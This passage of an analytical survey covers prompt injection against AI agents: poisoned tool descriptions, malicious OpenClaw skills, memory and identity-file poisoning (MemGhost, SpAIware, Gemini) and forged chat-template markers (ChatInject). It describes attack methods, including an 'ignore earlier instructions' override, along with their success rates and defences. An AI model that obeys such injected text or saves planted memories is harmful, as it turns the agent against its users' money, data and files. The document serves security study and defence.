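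Wang and colleagues marked the hostile text as important, which raised the average success rate by 2 points. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the marker cut the success rate for changed details from 47.7% to 6.4%, perhaps because that model had learned to treat it as a sign of an attack.

#### A standing instruction needs an occasion

Wang and colleagues also moved hostile instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect injection, into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it. They were written for tool outputs, which the model reads just as it decides what to do next. A tool description is in the prompt from the start, among many others, and a bare command there doesn't specify when to act. The descriptions that worked included a trigger, an action and a reason for the action.

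This experiment used only one small model, but its result fits the one for rules files, where the heading about a first step indicated when to follow the instruction and the excuse proved unnecessary. It also means that tests of indirect injection can't replace tests of system prompt injection. A model could ignore every InjecAgent-style instruction in a description and still obey one that specifies when it applies.

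Smaller studies also find that models rely heavily on tool descriptions. *MCPXKIT* (2025) ran each of its attacks ten times and reports success rates above 70% for tool shadowing, with similar rates for descriptions that only claimed their tool was the best available. Such claims are hard to distinguish from advertising. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists embedding rules in descriptions among the common mistakes of tool developers. If descriptions from honest servers also contain such rules, those from a hostile server are harder to notice.

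*MCPTox* tested no models newer than mid-2025, so its percentages probably don't describe current agents. It also measured only the tool calls that models chose, so its results don't account for clients that ask for confirmation before each call, which would give the user a chance to notice a changed recipient.

### Skills and the guidance they load at start-up

Skills add more text to an agent's context than tool descriptions do. An OpenClaw skill has a short description in the system prompt and a main file, SKILL.md, which the agent opens when a task calls for it. The skill can also include a hook that runs at start-up and adds whole guidance files to the context before the user types anything.

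The description and the start-up guidance clearly count as standing instructions. SKILL.md is a borderline case, because the agent opens it partway through a task, as it would a web page. But the system prompt directs the agent to it, and *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) notes that the loaded text then influences the model's reasoning. The user also installed the skill so that the agent would follow its instructions.

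Users can read all of these files before installing a skill, but few are likely to read them closely. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* describes hostile skills with 500 to 700 lines of documentation. According to MITRE (2026), an installed skill runs with all of the agent's privileges and can write directly to the agent's memory. On a personal agent, those privileges may include access to the user's files, email and saved passwords.

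#### Trojan's Whisper

In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that use start-up hooks. They found 134 popular skills with such hooks, including one with 221,000 downloads that adjusts the agent's behavior as it learns the user's habits. A hook would therefore not make an attacker's skill look unusual.

Their attack, which they call guidance injection, places a harmful practice among sound ones in text that reads like notes on how experienced engineers work. The text contains no orders to the agent. In one demonstration, it described .git directories, which hold a project's version history, as temporary files that were safe to remove. When the user later made a vague request to free some disk space, the agent used the guidance to interpret it and deleted the directories.

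The attacker also words the guidance as official practice and describes asking for confirmation as inefficient. The harmful idea is spread over several paragraphs, between accurate technical notes, so that a reviewer finds no single sentence to object to. Fazhong Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write and revise such text until a draft satisfied two automated evaluators, one that predicted whether an agent would act on it and another that searched it for signs of malice.

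The researchers made 26 skills. Ten were meant to make the agent run harmful commands, eight to make it give unsafe advice, and eight to put advertising or other unwanted content in its output. They installed each skill in OpenClaw, on a machine set up with a fictional developer's home directory containing fake keys and passwords, and tried two requests on each of six models, for a total of 312 runs. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Max, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all recent at the time.

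Overall attack success rates ranged from 16.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 64.2% on DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Opus 4.6 was vulnerable only to skills that promoted malicious software packages, an attack that worked almost every time on the other five models. Existing scanners missed nearly all the malicious skills.

#### How far those success rates can be trusted

The paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 52 user requests and a top rate of 64.2%, the introduction gives 78 requests and 89%, and an appendix gives 26 requests. With 52 runs per model, neither 16.0% nor 64.2% works out to a whole number of successes, so both are presumably averages over attack categories.

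A more serious problem is that in some tests the user nearly asks for the harmful act. In the test of a skill meant to steal credentials, the user asks the agent to collect the user's SSH keys and cloud passwords and package them for a move to a new computer. An agent without any hostile guidance might well do that, and would be right to. In another test, the user asks how to intercept a program's traffic, including its keys, and the attack counts as successful if the agent explains how.

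A run without the hostile guidance would separate the two effects, but Fazhong Liu and colleagues report one only for DeepSeek. In that run, the harmful outcome never occurred in three of the six categories. It occurred half the time in the category for programs that keep running after a restart, because users had asked for scheduled jobs and automatic restarts. The researchers call this baseline clean, which is hard to accept for that category. Δ, the success rate with the hostile guidance minus the rate without it, can't be calculated for the other five models.

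Some of the results avoid this problem. In one, a user asked about the weather and got a correct forecast followed by a sponsor's message, which nothing in the question could have prompted. The deletion of version history is similarly convincing, because few people who want more disk space want to lose that history. *Trojan's Whisper* is therefore good evidence that start-up guidance can steer recent models without a direct command, but weaker evidence of how often this leads to serious harm.

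### Hostile skills on the marketplace

Large-scale attacks have occurred on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. The security company Koi began checking the marketplace in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated campaign, ClawHavoc, on February 1.

Counts of malicious skills vary by source. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that Koi found 341 among 2,857 skills (about 12%), and that a later Bitdefender scan found more than 824 among over 10,700 (about 8%). By February 5, another team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* attributes 677 of these to a single account, while *ASTELD* reports 354 for the largest publisher.

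Most of the skills described in accounts of ClawHavoc delivered ordinary malware, programs that steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, so such figures should not be read as a count of system prompt injections. A typical skill claimed to need extra software and gave instructions for installing it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined a skill called yahoofinance that did nothing with financial data. Its text served only to make the agent pass the attacker's installation steps on to the user.

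*ASTELD* describes ClawHavoc as an attack through natural-language payloads. This fits how the malware got onto people's machines, since the text had to get an agent or its user to run it. But once the program runs, the harm no longer depends on the model, and the same trick works in a web page or a software manual. A skill is relevant to system prompt injection when the agent does the damage itself by following the skill's text. The analysis of skills by VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, covers both downloaded code and instructions that could push the agent into unsafe behavior.

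#### MITRE's case study

MITRE, the research organisation that maintains the ATLAS catalogue, investigated OpenClaw in February 2026. One of its cases is a January demonstration in which researchers published a skill containing a hidden hostile prompt that could make the agent run any code on the user's computer. According to MITRE, the skill doesn't need to break the system because it can instruct the system to compromise itself.

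The skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The researchers had also exploited flaws in the marketplace to make the skill look trustworthy, so the download count doesn't show that 4,000 users were compromised. MITRE describes what the hidden prompt could have done but reports no theft.

The same MITRE document rates how far each technique has progressed. It lists supply-chain compromise through skills as "realized", meaning that attackers have used it, but prompt injection through skills, messages and search results only as "demonstrated". This is consistent with what was known about ClawHub in early February, when the known attacks relied on malware and researchers had done most of the work on injected instructions.

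#### ClawdPwned

*ClawdPwned*, a survey of 2,556 published skills, classified 49 (about 2%) as likely malicious. This is a sixth of the share that Koi found in a collection of similar size. The two teams may have collected skills at different times, before and after removals, or used different criteria for what counts as malicious.

The five skills it names include both kinds. Two are malware, one posing as a LinkedIn application helper and the other as a cryptocurrency trading tool. A third, called buy-anything, collects full credit card details and makes purchases without further approval. A fourth manipulates votes on Reddit from several accounts, and a fifth fills the agent's memory with text the attacker controls.

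The last three are closer to system prompt injection, but only the memory skill clearly works by corrupting text that the agent treats as its own. The buy-anything skill might be reckless rather than hostile, since its users presumably want it to buy things. The Reddit skill shares its name with one in OpenSourceMalware's timeline of the malware wave, so it may also have been malware.

*ClawdPwned* also reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information and that 69.6% fetched and ran outside code. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of skills out of 49, so the percentages must use a different base. If the second figure is roughly right, most of the malicious skills were at least partly malware.

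#### Five skills that escaped blocking

After the first wave, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five hostile skills still available for download.

| Skill | What it did | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| tradingview-ai-indicator-assistant | Sent the agent to a page with a command that installed a password stealer | Malware |
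| ai-tradingview-assistant-for-macos | The same | Malware |
| omnicogg | Installed a password stealer, hidden in a file padded to 22 megabytes | Malware |
| money-radar | Recommended financial products through the publisher's paid links | Instructions |
| letssendit | Had agents pay cryptocurrency into the publisher's wallet | Instructions |

The money-radar skill offered comparisons of banks, brokers and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before every answer and always use the referral links in that list. The publisher earned commission when users followed the links. The comparison looked to users like their own agent's work, and the publisher could change the recommended products at any time without editing the skill.

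This resembles SmartShoes, the biased shopping assistant that Chang and colleagues built as an experiment, but here someone did it for money. It also fits the definition of system prompt injection better, because the person who installs a skill on a personal agent is the operator and has agreed only to financial advice.

The letssendit skill organised a cryptocurrency token launch. Agents that installed it pooled their users' funds in the publisher's wallet. The publisher could then buy the token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and later sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this fraud but doesn't describe what the users understood when they joined, and some may have wanted to speculate. An agent that sends its user's money to a launch the user chose is not being turned against the user in the same way as one that secretly steers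 financial advice.

Unit 42 gives no figure for money lost or users harmed in either case. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. The two instruction-based skills are still among the clearest real examples of this attack, because they worked entirely by getting the agent to follow their text, without needing to put malware on anyone's computer.

#### Skills that change after installation

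The publisher of money-radar could change the agent's advice by editing a file on its own server. Terra Security's *We Asked OpenClaw How to Hack It. It Gave Us the Blueprint* demonstrates a more general version of this technique. OpenClaw periodically wakes the agent and tells it to read HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. Terra's researchers made a harmless skill that asks the user to add one line to that file directing the agent to the skill's maintenance routine. The routine checks the skill's public repository for updates and applies any procedures listed in the changelog.

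The skill contains no hostile instructions when the user installs it. Later the attacker adds one to the changelog, for example to send the agent's configuration file to an outside address, and the agent carries it out at the next heartbeat. OpenClaw marks text from web pages and emails as untrusted, but it doesn't mark files in the agent's workspace, and the changelog is a local file by the time the model reads it. The heartbeat itself arrives as a user prompt, so the attack works without reaching the system message.

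OpenClaw did not accept this as a vulnerability. It considers workspace files trusted by design, and says a user who points HEARTBEAT.md at someone else's routine has chosen to trust that person. That is true of the routine the user read, but much less convincing for instructions added later, which the user had no chance to approve or reject. OpenClaw agreed with Terra that code scanners have more trouble with malicious prose.

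## Memory and identity files that an agent rewrites itself

An agent with persistent memory can write to its own standing instructions, so an attacker may only need it to read a hostile text once and save part of it. Suppose the shop's agent keeps a memory file. The attacker sends an email that mentions, in passing, that the shop has moved its refunds to a new payment processor, and gives an account. The attack then takes four steps:

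1. The agent opens the email with its mail tool. The text arrives as a tool message, which carries no authority.
2. The model decides that the news is worth keeping, or follows an instruction in the email to keep it, and writes a line to its memory file.
3. The session ends, and the email drops out of the conversation.
4. When the next session starts, the agent's software loads the memory file along with the standing instructions, before any customer has typed a word.

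The text gains its authority at step 4, when an indirect injection becomes a system prompt injection. But the evidence that a stranger wrote it usually disappears at step 2. The model can see the sender while the email is open, but the saved line normally doesn't record its source, so by the next day it looks like any other note the agent made. OpenClaw puts MEMORY.md into the system prompt, so text that arrived with the lowest authority ends up with the operator's.

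The same thing can happen to identity files such as SOUL.md and USER.md, because OpenClaw lets the agent revise them as it learns about its owner.

### ChatGPT and Gemini, 2024–2025

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated this on chatbots soon after they gained memory features. In May 2024 he reported to OpenAI that a website could make ChatGPT store false memories about a user. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

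Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more damaging version that he sent OpenAI a month later. The planted memory was an instruction for ChatGPT to include an invisible image in its replies and put the user's messages in the image's web address. When the ChatGPT app for Mac loaded the image, it sent those messages to the attacker's server. The memory was active in every new chat, so a single visit to a hostile page exposed everything the user typed afterwards.

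OpenAI's September 2024 fix for the ChatGPT Mac app closed only the image route. Rehberger noted that a website or document could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

Google had tried to block step 2 by restricting when Gemini could use sensitive tools. According to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory*, Gemini was not supposed to call them while it processed untrusted material such as emails and shared documents. Rehberger got around this by delaying the write. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a user asks Gemini to summarize a document. The document contains hidden instructions to end the summary with an inviting question and to save certain false facts if the user answers. When the user says yes, Gemini treats the save as the user's own request and writes the false facts to its memory.

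Rehberger reported this to Google in December 2024, and Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The attack does need a user who keeps chatting about a malicious document, and Gemini displays a notice with a link whenever it saves something.

A false memory matters more when the assistant can take actions. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study that demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini-based assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The study's five categories of attack included permanent memory poisoning and tool misuse.

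### Three demonstrations on OpenClaw

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* starts with an employee who has connected OpenClaw, running on a model such as GPT-5.2, to the company's Slack and Google Workspace. The agent processes a document with ordinary business text at the top and a hidden instruction further down. The instruction leads the agent to add the attacker's Telegram bot as a new chat connection. From then on, the attacker can give the agent orders the same way its owner does.

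Through this channel, the attacker has the agent create a Windows scheduled task that writes the attacker's text into SOUL.md every two minutes. The text directs the agent to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server, so the attacker keeps control even after the owner removes the Telegram bot. If the owner deleted the text from SOUL.md, the task would restore it within two minutes. Windows runs the task without the model, so the owner would have to find and remove the task separately.

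The hidden instruction in the document only opened the channel and didn't change SOUL.md. By the time the attacker edits that file, they can already run commands on the employee's computer, and Zenity's researchers went on to install ordinary remote-control malware. The edit therefore makes the attacker harder to remove but adds little to what they can do. Zenity Labs gives no success rate for the attack.

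*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, describes an attack that begins when a user asks the agent to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page imitates the model's own reasoning and gets the agent to download and run a script without asking for approval. The script adds lines to HEARTBEAT.md, one of the files whose raw text OpenClaw copies into the system prompt of each new session. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature also has the agent follow this file every 30 minutes by default. The added lines tell the agent to check the attacker's server for tasks, and in the demonstration one task was to hand over the owner's stored API keys.

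The model's only mistake here is running the script. It doesn't control what goes into HEARTBEAT.md, so training it to be careful about what it saves to memory wouldn't help. In a smaller demonstration, the team did get the model to edit its own memories, and it then wrote only in capital letters in every session.

McCauley and colleagues compare OpenClaw's design with "write xor execute", an old security rule that a program shouldn't be able to modify the instructions it is running. An agent's system prompt works as part of its program, and OpenClaw's agent can edit much of its own system prompt.

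An attacker can do harm with planted text without stealing anything. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a case study in which an attacker puts a made-up policy into the agent's memory, and the agent then cites it to refuse a harmless request in later sessions. A user could easily mistake the refusal for ordinary caution.

### The chance of saving and the chance of obeying

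These demonstrations establish that the attack is possible but not how often it works, which depends on two probabilities. Let S be the event that the agent saves the hostile text, and O the event that it acts on the text when a suitable request comes along. Then

Pr(S and O) = Pr(S) × Pr(O | S).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the email about the new payment processor has a 30% chance of getting into the shop's memory file, and that the agent follows the note for 60% of refunds once it is there. The chance that the email diverts the next refund is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. A defence that halves either probability reduces this to 9%.

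With several refunds, the two probabilities no longer count equally. If the agent decides afresh each time, the chance that at least one of the next five refunds goes to the attacker is

0.3 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 30%,

which is almost the whole chance that the agent saved the note. Halving the rate of obedience lowers this only to about 25%, while halving the rate of saving lowers it to about 15%. The expected number of stolen refunds falls by half in both cases, from 0.9 to 0.45. But a shop that wants to lose nothing at all gains more from keeping the note out of the file.

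An attack can look more reliable than it is if it is judged by how often its false records are saved to an agent's memory. MINJA, a 2025 attack, plants such records through ordinary queries. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a saving rate of over 95% and an attack success rate of over 70%. It also mentions criticism that the test conditions were idealised.

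### Your Agent, Their Asset

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured both probabilities on a live OpenClaw agent. (This is Zijun Wang of UC Santa Cruz, not Zhiqiang Wang, who led *MCPTox*.) The agent ran on a Mac Mini and had working access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. Stripe was in test mode and the researchers owned every receiving email address, so nobody lost money or data.

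The study divides what an agent keeps between sessions into capability (its skills), identity (files such as SOUL.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md) and knowledge (MEMORY.md). The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes, of which six leak private data, such as a passport scan or API keys, and six are hard to undo, such as refunding all recent charges or deleting the agent's workspace. Each model faced 88 cases: 12 without poisoning, 24 that poisoned knowledge, 26 that poisoned identity and 26 that poisoned capability. The researchers ran the whole set five times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

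In one case that closely resembles the shop's problem, the attacker uses the first session to have the agent record a made-up habit of issuing refunds in batches. In the second session, the agent receives a request for "the usual refund pass" and refunds the charges at once. Without the false record, it treats a batch of refunds as a serious step and checks first.

| Part poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
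|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

The average attack success rate rose from 24.6% without poisoning to 74.4% with poisoned knowledge, 64.3% with poisoned identity and 68.3% with poisoned capability. The rate without poisoning is well above zero because the second message already asks for something risky, and the models sometimes complied. Poisoned knowledge added about 62 percentage points on Sonnet 4.5 and 34 on Opus 4.6.

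The capability row combines two kinds of attack. In 14 of the 26 cases, the harmful part was code inside a skill's script, which most models ran without reading. These attacks succeeded between 77% and 100% of the time, but they are ordinary malware. The other 12 put hostile text in the skill's SKILL.md file, and they worked 75.0% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3% on Opus 4.6. Zijun Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's architecture and not in particular models. The script results support that conclusion much better than the text results, which differed widely between these two models.

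#### What the agents saved and what they obeyed

In half of the knowledge cases, the attacker stated the false fact earlier in the same conversation rather than through a file, and the agent only had to act on it. Comparing these cases with the ones that used MEMORY.md gives a rough measure of how much more an agent trusts text when it is in memory.

| Model | Saved to MEMORY.md | Obeyed from MEMORY.md | Obeyed from the conversation | Saved to identity files | Obeyed from identity files |
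|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 80.0% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 83.3% | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 65.4% | 60.8% |

Opus 4.6 acted on the attacker's facts twice as often when they came from its memory file as when they came from the conversation. For GPT-5.4, the source made almost no difference. The average rate across the four models was 91% for facts from memory and 70% for facts from the conversation.

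To measure obedience separately, the researchers wrote the hostile text into the files before the session began. Multiplying the two rates therefore only approximates the success rate of the full attack. For GPT-5.4's identity files, the product is 0.962 × 0.762, or 73%, but the full attack succeeded 63.1% of the time. Part of the gap may be noise, since the result varied by several points from run to run. An agent may also write a weaker hostile note than an attacker would.

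The saving rates warrant more caution because the researchers sent the hostile text over Telegram, the same channel they used for the owner's requests. They therefore measured how often an agent records a plausible note when its owner seems to ask for it, and a high rate is to be expected. An attacker who can only leave text in an email or on a web page is in a much weaker position, so the saving rates don't indicate how often that attacker would succeed in getting a note saved. The study's figures on obedience are still informative for that case.

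#### Results of the defences

Zijun Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates. Each defence adds text to part of the agent's own files.

| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risks, in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety principles, in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
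| GuardianClaw, a skill with a checklist | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

GuardianClaw has the agent go through five questions before any action with real consequences, such as whether the owner clearly asked for it and whether it can be undone. It worked well only when the researchers loaded it at the start of every session. When they only installed it, the agent didn't open it on its own, and knowledge attacks still succeeded 71.7% of the time.

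The checklist also suits these attacks. It warns the agent against acting on stored notes alone and against soft labels such as "the usual", the wording used in the refund attack. An attacker who had read the checklist would choose other words, so the 17.5% and 9.2% figures are probably optimistic. The study doesn't measure how often GuardianClaw delays legitimate work.

A fourth measure is an instruction for the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its files and wait for approval. This cut the average rate at which hostile text got into the files from 87% to 5%. It also cut the rate for legitimate updates from 100% to about 6%, which the researchers present as a basic conflict between safety and an agent's ability to learn. The conflict may be milder, because they counted whether the file had changed, so a legitimate update still awaiting approval apparently counted as blocked.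 The hostile and legitimate requests were also similar in form, which left the model little basis for telling them apart.

### One email from a stranger

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the harder first step in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026). In each case, the agent checks an inbox that contains several ordinary emails and one from the attacker. A later session includes a question whose answer the false memory should affect. *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one case, in which the false memory was that the user's daily limit on a money-transfer service had gone up to $10,000.

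The researchers tried five simple hand-written designs, most of which plainly asked the model to save the text and not mention it. The strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, saved nothing. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, however, GPT-5.4 saved every false memory it received over Telegram. The texts differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the choice of channel matters a lot.

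Zhang and colleagues then trained a model, MemGhost, to write better emails. It practised on an imitation agent that the researchers ran. Its reward was roughly a score for getting the text saved multiplied by a score for how discreet the agent's reply was, so an email that got nothing saved scored zero. The saving score also fell to a fifth if the text went into notes that the agent only searches from time to time, because a false memory there might never resurface. After training, MemGhost writes a single email without any contact with its target.

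The table shows the results on 56 cases that MemGhost hadn't trained on. In background runs, the agent checks the inbox on a schedule and may not message the user. In foreground runs, the user asks the agent to check the inbox and reads its reply.

| Agent and mode | Saved | Obeyed later | Saved, hidden and obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, background | 54 | 49 | 49 |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, foreground | 53 | 49 | 42 |
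| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6, background | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6, foreground | 29 | 27 | 27 |

In the background runs, once the text was in memory, GPT-5.4 acted on it in 49 of 54 cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 40 of 41. The selection of cases inflates these rates. The researchers put each of 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw's files and kept only the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behavior, so its rate without selection was about 54%. A real attacker could make the same selection on a private copy of OpenClaw, so the higher rates are realistic for someone willing to do that work.

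The emails also worked on two other agents, NanoClaw and Hermes, and on a memory system that stores notes in a searchable database. The emails were least effective in cybersecurity cases, where the models sometimes declined to act on a false memory they had already saved.

When the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, the success rate of the full attack on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of these cases, but it usually revealed the attack, so the user could delete the entry. Background runs lack this safeguard because nobody asks for a report. The Hacker News points out that the tests begin with the email already in the inbox, so they don't measure how many such emails would get past a spam filter.

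### Use outside the laboratory

Businesses have tried to plant memories in people's assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in fields including finance, health and legal services. Many of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate such buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

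These prompts reach the model as the user's own message, so the first step is closer to user-side injection than to indirect injection, although the user didn't write the text. A user's request to remember something is normal, so the attack doesn't require the assistant to trust a stranger's web page.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many assistants saved the text or gave slanted advice because of it. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported in its own Copilot. The attempts it found came from companies promoting themselves, not from criminals.

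The attacks on SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md described above were all demonstrations by researchers, and none of the sources documents a victim who lost money or data because an agent had saved a stranger's text. The closest case is the ClawHub skill that filled an agent's memory with text the skill's publisher controlled, but the user had installed that skill. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes a head of threat intelligence who says that attackers do not yet use the technique widely and that most examples come from researchers.

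However, victims might not recognise such an attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a University of Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some poisoned agents behaved normally for much of the interaction, and checks on individual steps could miss the attack until its effects appeared. If the shop's agent misdirected a refund three weeks after reading an email, the staff would probably start by looking at the conversation from the day of the refund, which would contain nothing from the attacker.

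## Messages forged to look like system instructions

An attacker who can't write to the system prompt, an instruction file or the agent's memory can still forge text elsewhere that looks as if the operator wrote it. Suppose the attacker emails the shop again, but formats the refund sentence as a system message. The email reaches the agent as tool output, which carries no authority. If the model treats the sentence as a real system message, the attacker gains the operator's authority without changing anything the operator stores.

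### How a chat template marks roles

In outline, a chat template writes each message as an opening marker, a role name, the message text and a closing marker. If an email returned by a tool contains a closing marker followed by an opening marker and the word "system", the tool message seems to end early and a system message seems to begin. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that the model processes an instruction hidden in an email through the same internal mechanisms as a genuine one.

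In many models, each marker is a single reserved token. If the software that cuts text into tokens recognises a marker's spelling wherever it occurs, a marker typed into an email becomes the same token as a genuine one, and the model can't distinguish them. Safer software tokenizes each message's contents separately and adds the real markers itself, so a forged marker becomes a string of ordinary tokens.

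An application can also delete or alter anything in user messages and tool output that looks like a marker. It has to do this before the template joins the messages, because afterwards it can't tell the attacker's markers from its own. If the shop ran a downloaded model, it would have to check this handling itself, but with a hosted model it depends on the provider to handle markers correctly.

### Why imitations can work without real markers

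*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that four open models relied more on the style of the text than on markers to identify a message's source, so removing forged markers may not be enough to stop these attacks.

Researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different roles, such as user, tool and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. But when the researchers put text written by real users inside tool markers, the probe still gave it an average score of 76% to 88% as user text, depending on the model, so the style of the text had much the same internal effect as the user markers.

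To see whether this affects behavior, Ye and colleagues had an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarize web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a file of fake credentials. They kept the command the same in all 1,000 trials but varied the text around it. In some trials they used a plain statement that the user had written the command, and in others they used markers from other models. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's user score was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

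Forged reasoning was even more effective. The researchers added text to the web page that sounded like the model's own reasoning and justified the upload. Success rates rose to between 56% and 70%, though most of the models had obeyed the bare command no more than 2% of the time. In a separate test on harmful chat requests, changing the style of the forged reasoning but not its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw also imitated the model's reasoning.

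### ChatInject

Chang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *ChatInject*, measured how much forged markers help an attacker who controls part of a tool's output but can't see the user's request or the agent's prompt. (This is Hwan Chang of Chung-Ang University, not the Chang whose team built SmartShoes.)

The plain version of the attack tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then gives the attacker's command. With forged markers, that order appears in a system message and the command in a user message. A multi-turn variant replaces both with an invented seven-turn conversation, written by GPT-4.1, in which the user explains why an extra task is necessary and the assistant agrees to do it. The attacker can't hold a conversation with the agent, so the whole exchange sits inside one tool result. The researchers tested this conversation with plain speaker labels and with forged markers.

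They tried all four versions on six open models with public chat templates, using 1,054 cases from InjecAgent and 389 from AgentDojo. These were the attack success rates on AgentDojo:

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction with forged markers | Plain conversation | Conversation with forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 55.5% |
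| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 48.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 24.7% |
| Average | 5.2% | 32.1% | 20.0% | 39.0% |

On InjecAgent, forged markers raised the average from 15.1% to 45.9% for the instruction and from 7.7% to 52.3% for the conversation.

The attacks with the highest average success rates therefore combine forged markers with persuasion. On AgentDojo, the plain conversation, which has no forged markers, succeeded about four times as often as the plain instruction. On Qwen3 and Grok-2, it even succeeded more often than the instruction with forged markers. But Llama 4 and Kimi-K2 obeyed the instruction more often than the conversation when both had forged markers.

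The markers' effect was clearest in GPT-oss, which almost never obeyed the plain instruction but obeyed about half the time once the markers were added. The markers increased Grok-2's compliance much less. Hwan Chang and colleagues attribute this to Grok-2's template, which separates roles with a light marker and ordinary words, but a comparison of six models that differ in many other ways can't establish the cause.

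The attack also disrupts the user's task, which makes it easier to notice. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of users' tasks without an attack, 50.9% when attacked with the plain instruction, and 28.3% when the instruction had forged markers.

#### Models with secret templates

The makers of closed models don't publish their chat templates, but an attacker can try markers from an open model. On AgentDojo, GPT-oss's markers raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's markers raised it on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted better on AgentDojo, where the plain instruction succeeded 8.2% of the time and borrowed markers raised that to at most 10.3%. Five of the seven sets of markers lowered the rate. On InjecAgent, however, Qwen3's markers raised the success rate on Gemini from 1.4% to 27.4%.

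An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can combine markers from several models. The combination worked better than the plain instruction on all three models tested, and its results varied less than those of one model's markers chosen at random.

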